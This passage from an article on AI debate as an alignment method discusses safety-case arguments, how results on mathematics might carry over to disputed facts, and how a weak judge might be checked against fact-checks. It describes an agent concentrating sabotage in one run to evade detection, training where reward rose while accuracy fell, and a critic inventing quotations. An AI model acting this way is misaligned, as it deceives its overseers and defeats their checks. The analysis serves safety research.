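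The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The agent would average only 10 bad actions per run, but it could also reach that average by taking 50 in one run out of five and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the remaining errors could be coordinated. They would wipe the data centre between runs and accept a research paper only if it survived several separate debates. They don't claim this would be enough where a single error could be disastrous.

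They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of safety cases for AI alignment. In established safety engineering, developers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas in alignment they mostly use one to justify a system they have already built.

### From mathematics to disputed facts

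Nobody has shown that the results on mathematics carry over to disputed facts. A wrong mathematical solution usually contains a faulty step that the critic can name and the judge can recalculate. In the Halvern debate, no calculation will settle how to interpret the documents. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder for a model judge to recognise in subjects like this. Arnesen and colleagues did find a four-point gain on questions about texts, but the text was a story that was true by definition.

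Because the mathematics problems had an answer key, the researchers could also see when training was going wrong. Without the key, the runs in which reward rose while accuracy fell would have looked like successes. For subjects with no answer key, the DeepMind team suggests measuring progress with a more powerful model that takes no part in training. This method would miss any error that the more powerful model shares with the judge.

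Published fact-checks could provide a more independent test. Developers could train a proposer and a critic using only a weak judge's verdicts, then compare the proposer's answers with fact-checkers' labels that neither the debaters nor the judge had seen. Software that checks quotations would stop the critic from inventing them as it did in front of the weakened judge. But the critic could still learn to cast doubt on every true claim, so the developers would have to count false rejections as carefully as false acceptances.
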